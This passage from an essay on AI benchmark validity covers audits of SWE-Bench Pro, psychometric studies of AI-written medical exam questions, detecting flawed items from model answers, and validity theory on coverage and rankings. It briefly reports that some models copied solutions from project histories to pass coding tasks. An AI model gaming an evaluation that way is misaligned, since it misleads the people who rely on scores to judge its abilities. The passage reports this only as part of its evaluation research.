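When OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro. This benchmark has 731 public tasks in Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript, which were also extracted from repositories. Its makers tried to prevent mismatches between descriptions and tests by adding a human-written list of requirements to every task.

A LessWrong post, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, objected the next day. Its author had used Claude to audit 100 randomly chosen tasks, and the most common fault was that the tests barely checked the requested feature. Some tests were wrong. In one project, a bug had made the operator "is not one of" behave exactly like "is one of". The developers fixed this later, but the task uses the earlier tests, so an agent that implements the operator correctly fails.

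OpenAI carried out its own audit in July 2026 and published it as *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. AI agents then investigated each flagged task several times, with access to the code and the ability to run tests, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five experienced software engineers reviewed each flagged task. They formed an opinion from the description, the tests and the original fix before seeing the filter's analysis.

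The agent-assisted review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark, and the engineers found 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

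The gap between 200 and 249 doesn't show which review was more accurate. The largest disagreement was over weak tests, which the engineers named as the main fault in about 69 tasks and the agents in about 30. The engineers may have thought of more wrong solutions that would pass. But the agents could search the surrounding code, which sometimes makes the meaning of a vague instruction obvious, so some of the engineers' objections may have been mistaken.

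The number of broken tasks also depends on the counting rule. OpenAI reports that "not broken" was not the engineers' most common label for any of the 286 tasks. Counting every task whose most common label was some kind of fault would give 286 broken tasks, or 39% of the benchmark. OpenAI counted 249, presumably because it also required a certain severity or clearer agreement.

Neither review covered the other 445 tasks. The 34.1% is the share of the whole benchmark that engineers found broken by checking only the suspicious tasks, so the true share is probably higher. A later project that reviewed and repaired the complete set, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), gives some idea of what the filter might have missed. Its automated audits flagged 200 tasks, a separate list from OpenAI's. A final pass over every task found another 94 whose tests required something the instructions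 didn't state, and the audits had flagged few of these.

Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 tasks in all. That total isn't comparable to OpenAI's 249, because in 228 of the 480, they changed only the grading files or added a fact about the environment. The other 252 are closer to what OpenAI counted, although the two lists may not contain the same tasks, and Dan and colleagues found no confirmed fault in 21 of theirs.

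Their audits also let us directly compare reading tasks with trying them. In the first audit, an AI agent compared the instructions with the tests and the original fix without running anything, and a person checked its findings. This flagged 161 tasks. In the second, two strong models each attempted every task with two different sets of tools, and another model examined the failures. This flagged 54 tasks, including 39 that reading had missed. One of those tasks was to list the applications on a Mac. The instructions said to fall back on the name of the application's folder, so two of the four set-ups reported "Sample.app". The test required "Sample", because the original fix removes the ending, which the instructions didn't mention. No model had solved this task before, but all five systems the team tried solved it after the missing detail was added.

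The 23 engineers who checked the automated audits' flags rejected them on 45 tasks, so the audits were not reliable on their own. To test each repair, a second engineer who had seen neither the old task nor the original fix wrote a solution from the new instructions alone. The team kept the edit only if that solution passed the hidden tests. Claude Opus 5 now solves 99.4% of the 642 tasks in the repaired benchmark.

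### AI-written exam questions

Medical schools have tested AI-written questions more directly, by putting them in exams alongside human-written ones. Examiners judge a question partly by its discrimination, which is how well it separates students who are strong overall from those who are weak. One common measure is the share of top scorers who answer correctly minus the share of bottom scorers who do. If 80% of the top group and 45% of the bottom group get a question right, its discrimination is 0.35. Another measure is the correlation between getting the question right and the total score, usually with that question excluded from the total. Many examiners want at least 0.20 on either measure.

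Negative discrimination means weaker candidates do better on the question than stronger ones. This could easily happen with the fridge task if its stored answer is 52. The best pharmacists might notice the gap in the leaflet, decide that the limit applies to each occasion and answer 37, while the others add up the hours out of habit and get the mark.

Four studies from 2026 compare machine-generated questions with human-written ones. *Assessing the Utility of AI Versus Human-Created MCQs in Pediatric Medical Education* (Knight, McGee and Malau-Aduli) used questions that Microsoft Copilot wrote in 2024. *Human-Edited Generative AI-Assisted Multiple-Choice Questions in Postgraduate Family Medicine* (Sze, Lim and colleagues) used edited questions from ChatGPT-5.1. *Fine-Tuned Large Language Models for Generating Multiple-Choice Questions in Anesthesiology* (Hölzing, Meynhardt and colleagues)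 used a GPT model that the team trained on its department's lecture slides and old exams. *Psychometric properties and detectability of GPT-4o–generated multiple-choice questions* (Linde, Fichter and colleagues) covered radiology and two related specialties.

| Study | Test-takers | Review of the AI-written questions | Mean discrimination, AI-written | Mean discrimination, human-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
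| Paediatrics (Knight and colleagues) | 159 students | An examiner chose 25 of 120, and one consultant checked them | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| Family medicine (Sze and colleagues) | 73 doctors in training | Educators reviewed and edited them once, then the team made a final check | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Anaesthesiology (Hölzing and colleagues) | 157 students | One education specialist checked that they followed the rules of question writing | 0.08 | 0.09 |
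| Imaging (Linde and colleagues) | 82 students, 46 doctors | A team of five checked accuracy, relevance and clarity | 0.29 | 0.27 |

In the paediatrics exam, a consultant had confirmed that the AI-written questions were appropriate and had correct answers, yet three of the 25 had negative discrimination. None of the human-written questions did. An experienced consultant wrote those, and they had no formal peer review, so their better results aren't evidence for or against the value of approval. The AI-written questions came from an old, free model given prompts of about a sentence, and a current model might do better.

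The family medicine questions came from a newer model, and experts gave them more attention. Educators checked the medicine, the wording and the wrong options, and rewrote what they didn't like. Discrimination was still only half that of the human-written questions. Test-takers rated both sets about equally clear and relevant to their work. The difference in discrimination could be due to chance, since its p-value was 0.04 and Sze and colleagues had set a limit of 0.025 to account for making more than one comparison.

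Six of the 30 AI-written questions in that study had negative discrimination, compared with three of the human-written ones. That count overstates the problem, because with 73 test-takers a single question's correlation has a standard error of about 0.12. Even if every AI-written question had a true discrimination of 0.09, six or seven would still come out negative by chance. A negative value from a group this small is a reason to reread a question, but not to discard it.

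In anaesthesiology, both sets of questions separated students poorly, with no clear difference between the sets. Hölzing and colleagues excluded one human-written question because its discrimination was −0.22, and including it lowers the human average from 0.09 to about 0.07. The exam was also very easy, with about 80% of answers correct, and even a sound question does little to separate students when nearly all of them get it right. The education specialist checked how the questions were written but not whether the medicine was right, so the study provides no evidence about approval by subject experts.

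The imaging questions, which a team of five reviewed, had the highest discrimination, but the review may not be the reason. The test-takers included both students and practising doctors, and a question separates a varied group more easily than a uniform one. Among the students alone, discrimination was 0.20 for the AI-written questions and 0.18 for the human-written ones. Because the studies differ in their test-takers and in the exact formula they used, the numbers in the table are useful only for comparing the two kinds of question within a study.

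Linde and colleagues also asked four experts to rate the questions' appropriateness and teaching quality. The experts hardly agreed. The intraclass correlation, which measures agreement between graded ratings, was 0.18 for appropriateness and 0.07 for teaching quality. Yet the questions worked about as well as human-written ones in the exam.

None of the four studies recorded independent verdicts from a panel or gave test-takers the questions that reviewers had rejected, so they can't show whether a question with five approvals discriminates better than one with three. To find out, a developer would have to include both kinds in the same exam and compare the results. The paediatrics and family medicine studies do show that experts can check a question's content and still approve one that strong candidates get wrong more often than weak ones.

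### Using models' answers to find flawed tasks

Researchers can also calculate discrimination with AI models as the test-takers. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, did this to decide which questions experts should review first. For each of nine existing benchmarks, they collected answers from 40 to 91 models and marked each answer right or wrong.

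The method starts from an assumption that most benchmark developers make anyway, that one total score sums up how good a model is. Under this assumption and a few technical ones, the chance that a model with ability *θ* answers question *j* correctly is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *z*ⱼ))

where *z*ⱼ is the question's difficulty. This chance rises with ability for every question. A model that gets one question right is therefore more likely to be a strong model, and so more likely to get any other question right. It follows that no two questions should have a negative correlation, and that each question should correlate positively with the total score.

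If the five weakest of ten models pass a question and the five strongest fail it, results on that question will correlate negatively with results on most others. This may mean that the stored answer is wrong and the strong models are right. Truong and colleagues averaged each question's correlations with all the others and gave experts the 50 most suspicious questions from each benchmark. In the benchmark where this method worked best, the experts confirmed that 42 of the 50 (84%) were invalid.

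The 84% is the highest of nine results. The experts also reviewed only flagged questions, and several benchmarks had a single reviewer. Random checks can also find many faults. When the team inspected the first 100 questions of GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, about 30 were invalid, nearly all because of the grader. The method's benefit therefore depends on how many faults a reviewer would have found without it.

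Some of the faults it found would be very hard to spot from the question and its answer alone. One GSM8K problem asks for the total price of 20 popsicles at $0.25 and 4 ice cream bars at $0.50. The stored answer, $7, is correct, but the grader accepted "$7" and rejected "$7.00", so models that wrote prices in the same style as the question were marked wrong. The Stanford AI Lab points out in its summary of the work that reviewers have to look at models' answers to find such faults. Other researchers had already revised GSM8K, but the expert who checked the flagged questions still found 16 invalid ones that they had missed.

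In a safety benchmark, one request for a harmful stereotype used "bird" as slang for a woman. Models that didn't know the slang wrote harmless stories about actual birds and got better safety scores than models that understood the request. A panel might consider the question clear, and the problem appears only when weaker models outscore stronger ones.

The method can't detect a flaw that affects every model equally. If a stored answer is wrong and no model matches it, all of them fail, and the question has no correlation with anything. Models also share errors, as the measurements of AI panels showed, so a large group of similar models may provide less information than it seems. A sound question can also have negative correlations if it tests a different ability from the rest of the benchmark, so experts should review flagged questions before any are removed.

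Truong and colleagues recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations, because the flags became more accurate as the group grew larger and more varied. That is realistic for short questions with public results, but few developers could afford to run that many models on newly generated tasks that take an agent hours. They can still run a few strong models on every task and have someone read the failed attempts, as Dan and colleagues did with SWE-Bench Pro.

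## Why a set of approved tasks is not yet a valid benchmark

Even if every task that experts approve is sound, the benchmark's score can still mislead people, because experts approve tasks one at a time, whereas validity concerns what a score over all the tasks means.

The developer publishes 100 of these tasks as a benchmark of hospital pharmacy. Five pharmacists rightly approved all of them, but each is a clear version of the fridge task with different medicines and times.

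Suppose also that a hospital pharmacist's job consists of ten equally important kinds of work, one of which is storage. Model A gets 95% of storage tasks right but only 40% of tasks in the other nine areas. Model B gets 70% of storage tasks right and 80% of the others. The benchmark tests only storage, so it puts A ahead by 95% to 70%, although B would win by 79% to 45.5% on a test of the whole job. Adding 1,000 more storage tasks would measure A's storage score more precisely, but it would not give a better estimate of A's score on the whole job.

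Suppose a second benchmark has ten tasks from each kind of work, and the five pharmacists approve all of those too. Both benchmarks have 500 approvals from 500 verdicts, but only the second comes close to covering hospital pharmacy as a whole. Because the approval data are identical, no calculation based on them can distinguish the two benchmarks. A higher threshold or a larger panel wouldn't help.

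### What validity theory asks for

Psychologists have argued about this problem for a century, mostly about tests for people. The main American rules, the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, require both theory and evidence for each proposed use of a test's scores. Shepard (2016) points out that designing a test well from theory is therefore not enough. Validity also depends on how the scores are used. For example, the fridge benchmark is a reasonable test of whether a model can apply storage limits but a poor test of hospital pharmacy.

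Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl introduced construct validity in 1955, for attributes that nobody can observe directly. They proposed that researchers set out a theory of how the attribute relates to other attributes and to behaviour, then check whether test scores follow the same pattern. For example, if the theory predicts that good reasoners have good working memories, people who score well on a reasoning test should tend to score well on a memory test.

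Samuel Messick later treated all validity evidence as evidence about what scores mean. He wrote that a test can fail by leaving out something that belongs in it or by including something that doesn't. The fridge benchmark fails in the first way. The National Academies list his six aspects of construct validity, which range from a test's content to the consequences of using it.

Michael Kane described validation as an argument with several steps, each of which needs support. For the pharmacy benchmark, the first step might be that the grader marked the answers correctly. The next steps are that the model would do about as well on other tasks of the same kind, that success on such tasks correlates with success in a real pharmacy, and that a hospital can therefore let the model manage its stock. A panel's approval mostly supports the first step.

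The 2014 edition of the Standards names five sources of evidence.

| Source of evidence | What it could mean for a hospital pharmacy benchmark |
|---|---|
| Test content | Experts compare the whole set of tasks with the work of a hospital pharmacy. |
| Response processes | Developers read records of models' attempts to see whether the models worked out the answers or found shortcuts. |
| Internal structure | Scores on different kinds of pharmacy work relate to one another as the developer's theory predicts. |
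| Relations to other variables | Scores agree more closely with other pharmacy tests than with history tests, and they predict how many errors a model makes in supervised work. |
| Consequences | The hospital checks what happens when people rely on the score, for instance whether staff stop double-checking doses. |

A developer doesn't need all five for every claim. For example, a developer who only wants to know whether last week's update made a model worse at applying storage limits doesn't need a study of consequences.

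### Relevance and coverage

Defenders of expert panels can cite the 1999 edition of the Standards, which accepts "expert judgments of the relationship between parts of the test and the construct" as evidence (quoted in Sireci and Faulkner-Bond, 2014, *Validity evidence based on test content*). Sireci and Faulkner-Bond argue that for tests of specific knowledge and skills, evidence about content is the foundation of any case for validity.

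They also cite Robert Ebel's 1956 point that if a developer compares a test's scores with another measure instead of judging the test's content, someone still has to judge whether that measure has the right content. Expert judgement is therefore hard to avoid, and for a well-defined job it may be most of what a developer needs.

This is a good defence of asking experts about content, but most panels answer only part of the question. Sireci and Faulkner-Bond distinguish relevance, whether each task belongs to the field, from representation, whether the tasks together cover it. All 100 fridge tasks are relevant. Each would also get a perfect score on Lawshe's content validity ratio, which is based on how many experts call an item essential.

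Test developers seldom ask experts about coverage. In *Ensuring content validity of psychological and educational tests*, Beck (2020) examined 72 reports on how researchers had developed tests for people. Of the developers' 113 requests to experts, 41 were about subject-specific features of the items and 33 were about wording. Only five were about whether the items were a representative sample, and two were for help in defining the field. The reports came from German research programmes and two American journals, so the exact shares may not hold elsewhere.

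Reviews of AI benchmarks tend to have the same gap. The six criteria for SkillSafetyBench, for example, include whether a case fits its risk category, but not whether any important risks lack cases. Beck notes that even Kane, who expected an achievement test to survive expert review, did not think "the blessing of an expert committee" was enough by itself.

A generator can also write questions that are nearly all approved but vary little. *YourBench* (Shashidhar, Fourier and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that writes questions from documents a user supplies. Twenty trained annotators checked about 2,000 of its questions, with three judging each one. A question counted as valid if most of them found it clear, sensible, answerable from the source and properly cited. Of the questions that o3-mini wrote, 96% were valid, but they had low diversity and were often routine. Qwen2.5 32B's questions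 were among the most diverse, but a slightly smaller share were valid. A developer who chose a generator by approval rate alone would have picked o3-mini.

The two qualities don't have to conflict, since DeepSeek V3 did well on both. The diversity score is only a rough guide to coverage. A program calculated it from how much the questions differed in meaning, and a set of questions can differ widely in meaning and still leave out half the field.

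### A panel task that tests coverage

To test coverage, a developer can ask a group of experts to list the main areas of the work and weight each one, perhaps by how often it comes up and how much harm mistakes cause. The group should do this before seeing any tasks, because people who have just read 100 fridge tasks may overestimate the importance of fridges. Experts can then sort the tasks into these areas and look for gaps.

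A second group then sorts each task into the area it actually tests, or sets it aside if it fits none. This group shouldn't see the generator's labels. Sireci and Faulkner-Bond warn that experts who know what an item is meant to measure may rate the match too generously, perhaps without realising it.

Here is how the results might look for a more varied set of 100 pharmacy tasks.

| Area of work | Weight on the map | Tasks by the generator's labels | Tasks by the experts' sorting |
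|---|---|---|---|
| Storage and stock | 15% | 20 | 46 |
| Checking doses | 25% | 20 | 31 |
| Interactions and allergies | 25% | 20 | 9 |
| Preparing sterile medicines | 15% | 20 | 10 |
| Advising staff and patients | 20% | 20 | 0 |
| None of these | – | 0 | 4 |

The generator's labels show even coverage of the areas. It labelled 20 tasks as advice because each opens with a nurse phoning the pharmacy. The experts classified most of these as doses because the grader checks only the number of milligrams, not the solver's explanation.

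The developer can partly correct for the shortage of interaction tasks by giving each one more weight, but a score that depends so heavily on nine tasks will be imprecise. Weighting cannot make up for having no advice tasks. If a model has a weighted score of 80% on the other four areas, its score for the whole job could be from 64% to 84%, depending on how well it gives advice.

School testing has rules for how much coverage is enough. One method, developed by Norman Webb and described by Sireci and Faulkner-Bond, requires at least six items for each main area and at least one item for half or more of the specific objectives. The pharmacy set fails the first rule in one area, and the all-fridge set would fail it in nearly every area. Averages can hide disagreement here too, because a panel may find six tasks per area on average even though its members disagree about which six.

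The map might be wrong, for example if every expert who drew it works in the same kind of hospital. Other experts can check it by sorting the tasks into piles of similar ones without seeing the map. If they put nearly all the tasks in one pile, the set is narrow. Rating the similarity of every pair would give more detail, but 100 tasks make 4,950 pairs, so sorting is more practical. Sireci and Faulkner-Bond recommend at least ten experts for studies of test content, twice as many as on the pharmacists' panel. But sorting the whole benchmark takes each expert only a few hours, unlike reviewing the tasks one by one.

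The best time to sort the tasks is after all screening, because screening can change what a set covers. SWE-bench Verified lost most of its longer tasks during screening.

### How developers choose and defend their tasks

A benchmark's tasks are a sample from a much larger set that the developer could have used. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that 12.3% relied entirely on convenience sampling, taking whatever data were easy to get, and another 27.0% relied on it in part. Only 17.1% used any random sampling. More encouragingly, 55.2% at least partly used targeted sampling, in which developers define a range of tasks and deliberately choose from it.

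Even when every question is faultless, a convenient source can have gaps that no one reviewing the questions individually would notice. The AIME, an American mathematics competition, doesn't allow calculators, so its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic manageable. Bean and colleagues point out that a model's score on these questions would not predict how well it handles larger numbers.

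About 78% of the benchmarks defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Just over 61% treated the ability being measured as a combination of several parts, and Bean and colleagues recommend scoring such parts separately. Separate scores for storage and doses would show the difference between models A and B that a single pharmacy score would hide.

Only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence of construct validity, and the reviewers were fairly lenient, accepting a developer's suggestion that the design captured users' intentions better than earlier benchmarks did. About 35% compared the benchmark with others that measure something similar, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. These figures are approximate because a second reviewer checked 46 of the papers and agreement was only moderate (chance-corrected coefficient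 of 0.52). The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without publishing at the main research conferences.

Bean and colleagues turned their findings into eight recommendations with a 27-item checklist. A panel's approval bears most directly on the item about verifying the quality and relevance of every task, especially in large or automatically generated sets. Other items include separately measuring side skills such as formatting, testing whether models have seen the tasks in training, and finding out whether models fail for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested.

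### Exams that could test 7% of the work

A generator's limits can restrict coverage before any expert sees a task. For example, in *Self-building benchmarks*, a working paper for the Brookings Institution, del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler (2025) had AI models write practical exams based on O*NET, a US government database that lists the duties of each occupation. They began with 2,058 core duties from 123 occupations in business and finance, management, and computing and mathematics.

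Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed the materials and tools that an exam on each duty would need. The researchers kept only the duties a model could be examined on remotely with text and data, without tools such as a web browser or a program for running code. That left 149 duties, or 7.2%. The share was 9.8% in business and finance but only 3.9% in computing and mathematics, where many duties require running code. These figures depend on the model's labels, so the true share could be higher or lower.

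For each of the 149 duties, a model wrote an exam made up of instructions, materials, an answer key and a scoring program. Automatic checks then tested, among other things, whether the program gave the answer key full marks. Claude's exams passed for 83% of the duties, Gemini 2.5 Pro's for 78% and o3's for 16%.

Suppose a panel had approved every exam and a model averaged 79% on them, close to the best median score in the study. If all the core duties count equally and nothing is known about how the model performs on the 93% that the exams leave out, its overall score could be anywhere from about 6% to about 98%. The omitted duties are those that need software, images or the internet, so they are not a random selection. A model that does well on paper exams could be much better or much worse at them.

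A task can also leave out part of a single duty. One of the duties on which models did best was monitoring and evaluating financial staff's performance, including recommending and carrying out promotions and dismissals. A written exam can test whether a model picks the right employee to promote, but not how it would handle the conversation with an employee it dismissed. An expert could truthfully approve the exam as clear and correct without considering that omission.

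Del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler acknowledge these limits and present the exams as a proof of concept. Newer generators that supply files and software environments can cover more of the work. Any developer can still publish the same kind of figure, the share of the field's duties that the pipeline can test.

### Starting from theory or from data

Coverage is about a test's content. Two recent proposals focus instead on the pattern of scores across benchmarks, and they differ on where that pattern should come from.

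In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) wants researchers to return to Cronbach and Meehl's idea of a nomological network, a map of how an ability relates to narrower tasks and to other abilities. Researchers would draw the network before writing any tasks. A network for reasoning might include tasks such as continuing a number sequence or solving a logic puzzle, and show a positive link to working memory and no link to emotional intelligence.

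The researchers would then build a benchmark for each kind of task and combine the results into a reasoning score. They would run many models and check whether the scores relate as the network predicts. If reasoning scores rise and fall with emotional intelligence scores, either the benchmarks or the network must be wrong, and Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first.

Freiesleben prefers this approach to two alternatives. In Denny Borsboom's account, the ability must exist inside the test-taker and cause the scores, which is hard to establish for a language model. Messick and Kane's approach avoids that requirement but, in Freiesleben's view, offers too little help with defining the ability.

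Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, starts from scores instead. The standard statistical model for this purpose is

score = loadings × abilities + error

where each loading states how strongly a benchmark depends on a hidden ability. A program estimates the loadings and the abilities from many models' scores. Two benchmarks that measure the same ability should both load heavily on it, and an unrelated benchmark should not. Kearns adds the size of each AI model, because larger models tend to do better at nearly everything and a program can easily mistake size for an ability.

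Kearns fitted several versions of a factor model to the scores of 4,395 models on 19 kinds of puzzle from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark. In the standard version, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the puzzles shared. In Kearns's version, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. They roughly corresponded to counting and simple parsing, to reasoning and semantic intuition, and to keeping track of several steps.

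Kearns credits this clearer picture largely to including size, but it probably came mostly from Kearns's rescaling of the scores to allow for guessing and for the way they flatten out near the top. A version with the rescaling but without size produced almost the same three factors, at 41%, 37% and 14%. Kearns's model also predicted scores on left-out puzzles better than an existing method on 12 of 19 occasions, but the average improvement was not statistically significant.

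Freiesleben and Kearns disagree most sharply over whether to start from theories of human ability. Freiesleben would start with the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a widely used scheme grouping human abilities under headings such as reasoning and memory, and revise it if necessary. Freiesleben argues that people will interpret a word like "reasoning" in its human sense anyway, so researchers should begin with that meaning. Kearns calls this top-down approach misguided because AI models, unlike humans, memorise test questions from the internet on a vast scale and have parameter counts that predict their scores.

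The evidence so far slightly favours Kearns. An earlier study that Kearns describes grouped the scores of 591 models according to the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory but did not find an acceptable fit. Freiesleben could reply that the benchmarks were poor measures of the abilities in that theory. Freiesleben's own example might also fail, because a reasoning test and an emotional intelligence test will probably correlate among AI models simply because bigger models do better on both.

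Freiesleben's approach has an important advantage for judging coverage, though. If a developer analysed only the 100 fridge tasks, Kearns's method could identify one clear ability but would not reveal that the other nine kinds of work existed. Somebody has to say in advance what belongs in the field. Kearns also recommends that future work test theories stated in advance, so the two positions are closer than they first appear.

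### What a preserved ranking leaves unproved

Developers of generated benchmarks often rely on a simpler check. They run the same models on the new benchmark and an established one, and see whether the models rank in the same order on both.

Shashidhar and colleagues compared machine-generated questions with MMLU, an older multiple-choice benchmark of academic subjects. Their system wrote new questions in seven subjects, using a few Wikipedia pages for each, at a cost of less than $2 per subject. The new questions were harder, but average scores on the new and original questions had a rank correlation of 1, meaning the order was identical. That correlation uses only seven data points, although the comparison covered eight models. Yuan and colleagues report a similar result for their improved generator. Across 21 models, scores on its questions had a correlation of 0.97 with scores on MMLU-Pro,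 a harder successor to MMLU.

Agreement this close is very unlikely to be luck, and it is evidence that the generated questions can distinguish strong models from weak ones. But many other sets of questions could do the same, because a model that is good at one thing is usually good at others. In Kearns's data, scores on two different kinds of puzzle had an average rank correlation of 0.64, which fell to 0.48 after allowing for model size.

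A narrow benchmark can therefore preserve a ranking too. Suppose a field has ten equally important kinds of work, and models' scores on any two of them correlate at *r*. Scores on one kind of work then correlate with the average of all ten at √((1 + 9*r*)/10). If *r* is 0.64, scores on the fridge tasks alone would correlate at 0.82 with scores for the whole job. In a group of models that differ more in overall strength, *r* might be 0.93, which would raise that correlation to 0.97, as high as Yuan and colleagues' figure. Their benchmark may well be much broader than that, but we can't tell from the correlation alone.

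A better test is whether each generated subject ranks models more like its own original than like other subjects. If the new astronomy questions rank models no more like the old astronomy questions than like the old anatomy questions, they may be measuring general strength. Shashidhar and colleagues don't report this comparison with their main results, but they do report a rank correlation of only 0.30 across 56 pairs of scores, each for one model in one subject. This doesn't prove that the rankings within subjects changed. If the new astronomy questions were much harder than the old ones and the new anatomy questions were not, the correlation would fall even if the models kept the same order within every subject.

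Stable model rankings also don't show that the tasks are sound. Yuan and colleagues' generated benchmarks had slightly more wrong answers than the human-written ones but ranked models in almost the same order. Model rankings on Humanity's Last Exam likewise barely changed after reviewers corrected hundreds of its questions.

A matching order also doesn't show what a particular score means. If a hospital had decided that 80% on an older test was good enough, it could not apply the same figure to a harder one. Any doubts about the old benchmark also apply to the new one, as Ebel's argument implies. If MMLU leaves out part of a subject, a generated copy that agrees with it perfectly may leave out the same part.

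### Matching claims to evidence

A developer can often avoid these problems by claiming less. Success on AutoSciBench's tasks, for example, could support the claim that a model can analyse supplied data and reach a known answer. To claim that the benchmark measures research skill, its developers would also need tasks that test whether a model can choose a question, design a study and notice that a result is wrong.

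| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| "The tasks are clear" | Independent expert verdicts on the final wording, including some from experts who solved the tasks without seeing the answers |
| "The grading is fair" | Different correct solutions, and plausible wrong ones, run through the grader |
| "The generator is reliable" | Approval rates for a random sample of first drafts from many sources, with a margin of error and an estimate of how often the experts miss flaws |
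| "The tasks cover the field" | A weighted map that experts drew before seeing the tasks, a blind sorting of the final set, and a list of the gaps |
| "This can replace an older benchmark" | Matching rankings within each subject and among models of similar strength, plus evidence that the older benchmark is valid |
| "Model A is better than model B at this work" | Good coverage, a margin of error for the difference, and a check that neither model has seen the tasks or gains from having written them |
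| "The score measures research skill" | A definition of research skill, tasks for each of its parts, closer agreement with other measures of research than with unrelated tests after allowing for model size, and success in predicting the quality of new research |
| "A model with this score can do the job" | Results from supervised real work, including the rate of serious errors, and a record of what happens once people rely on the model |
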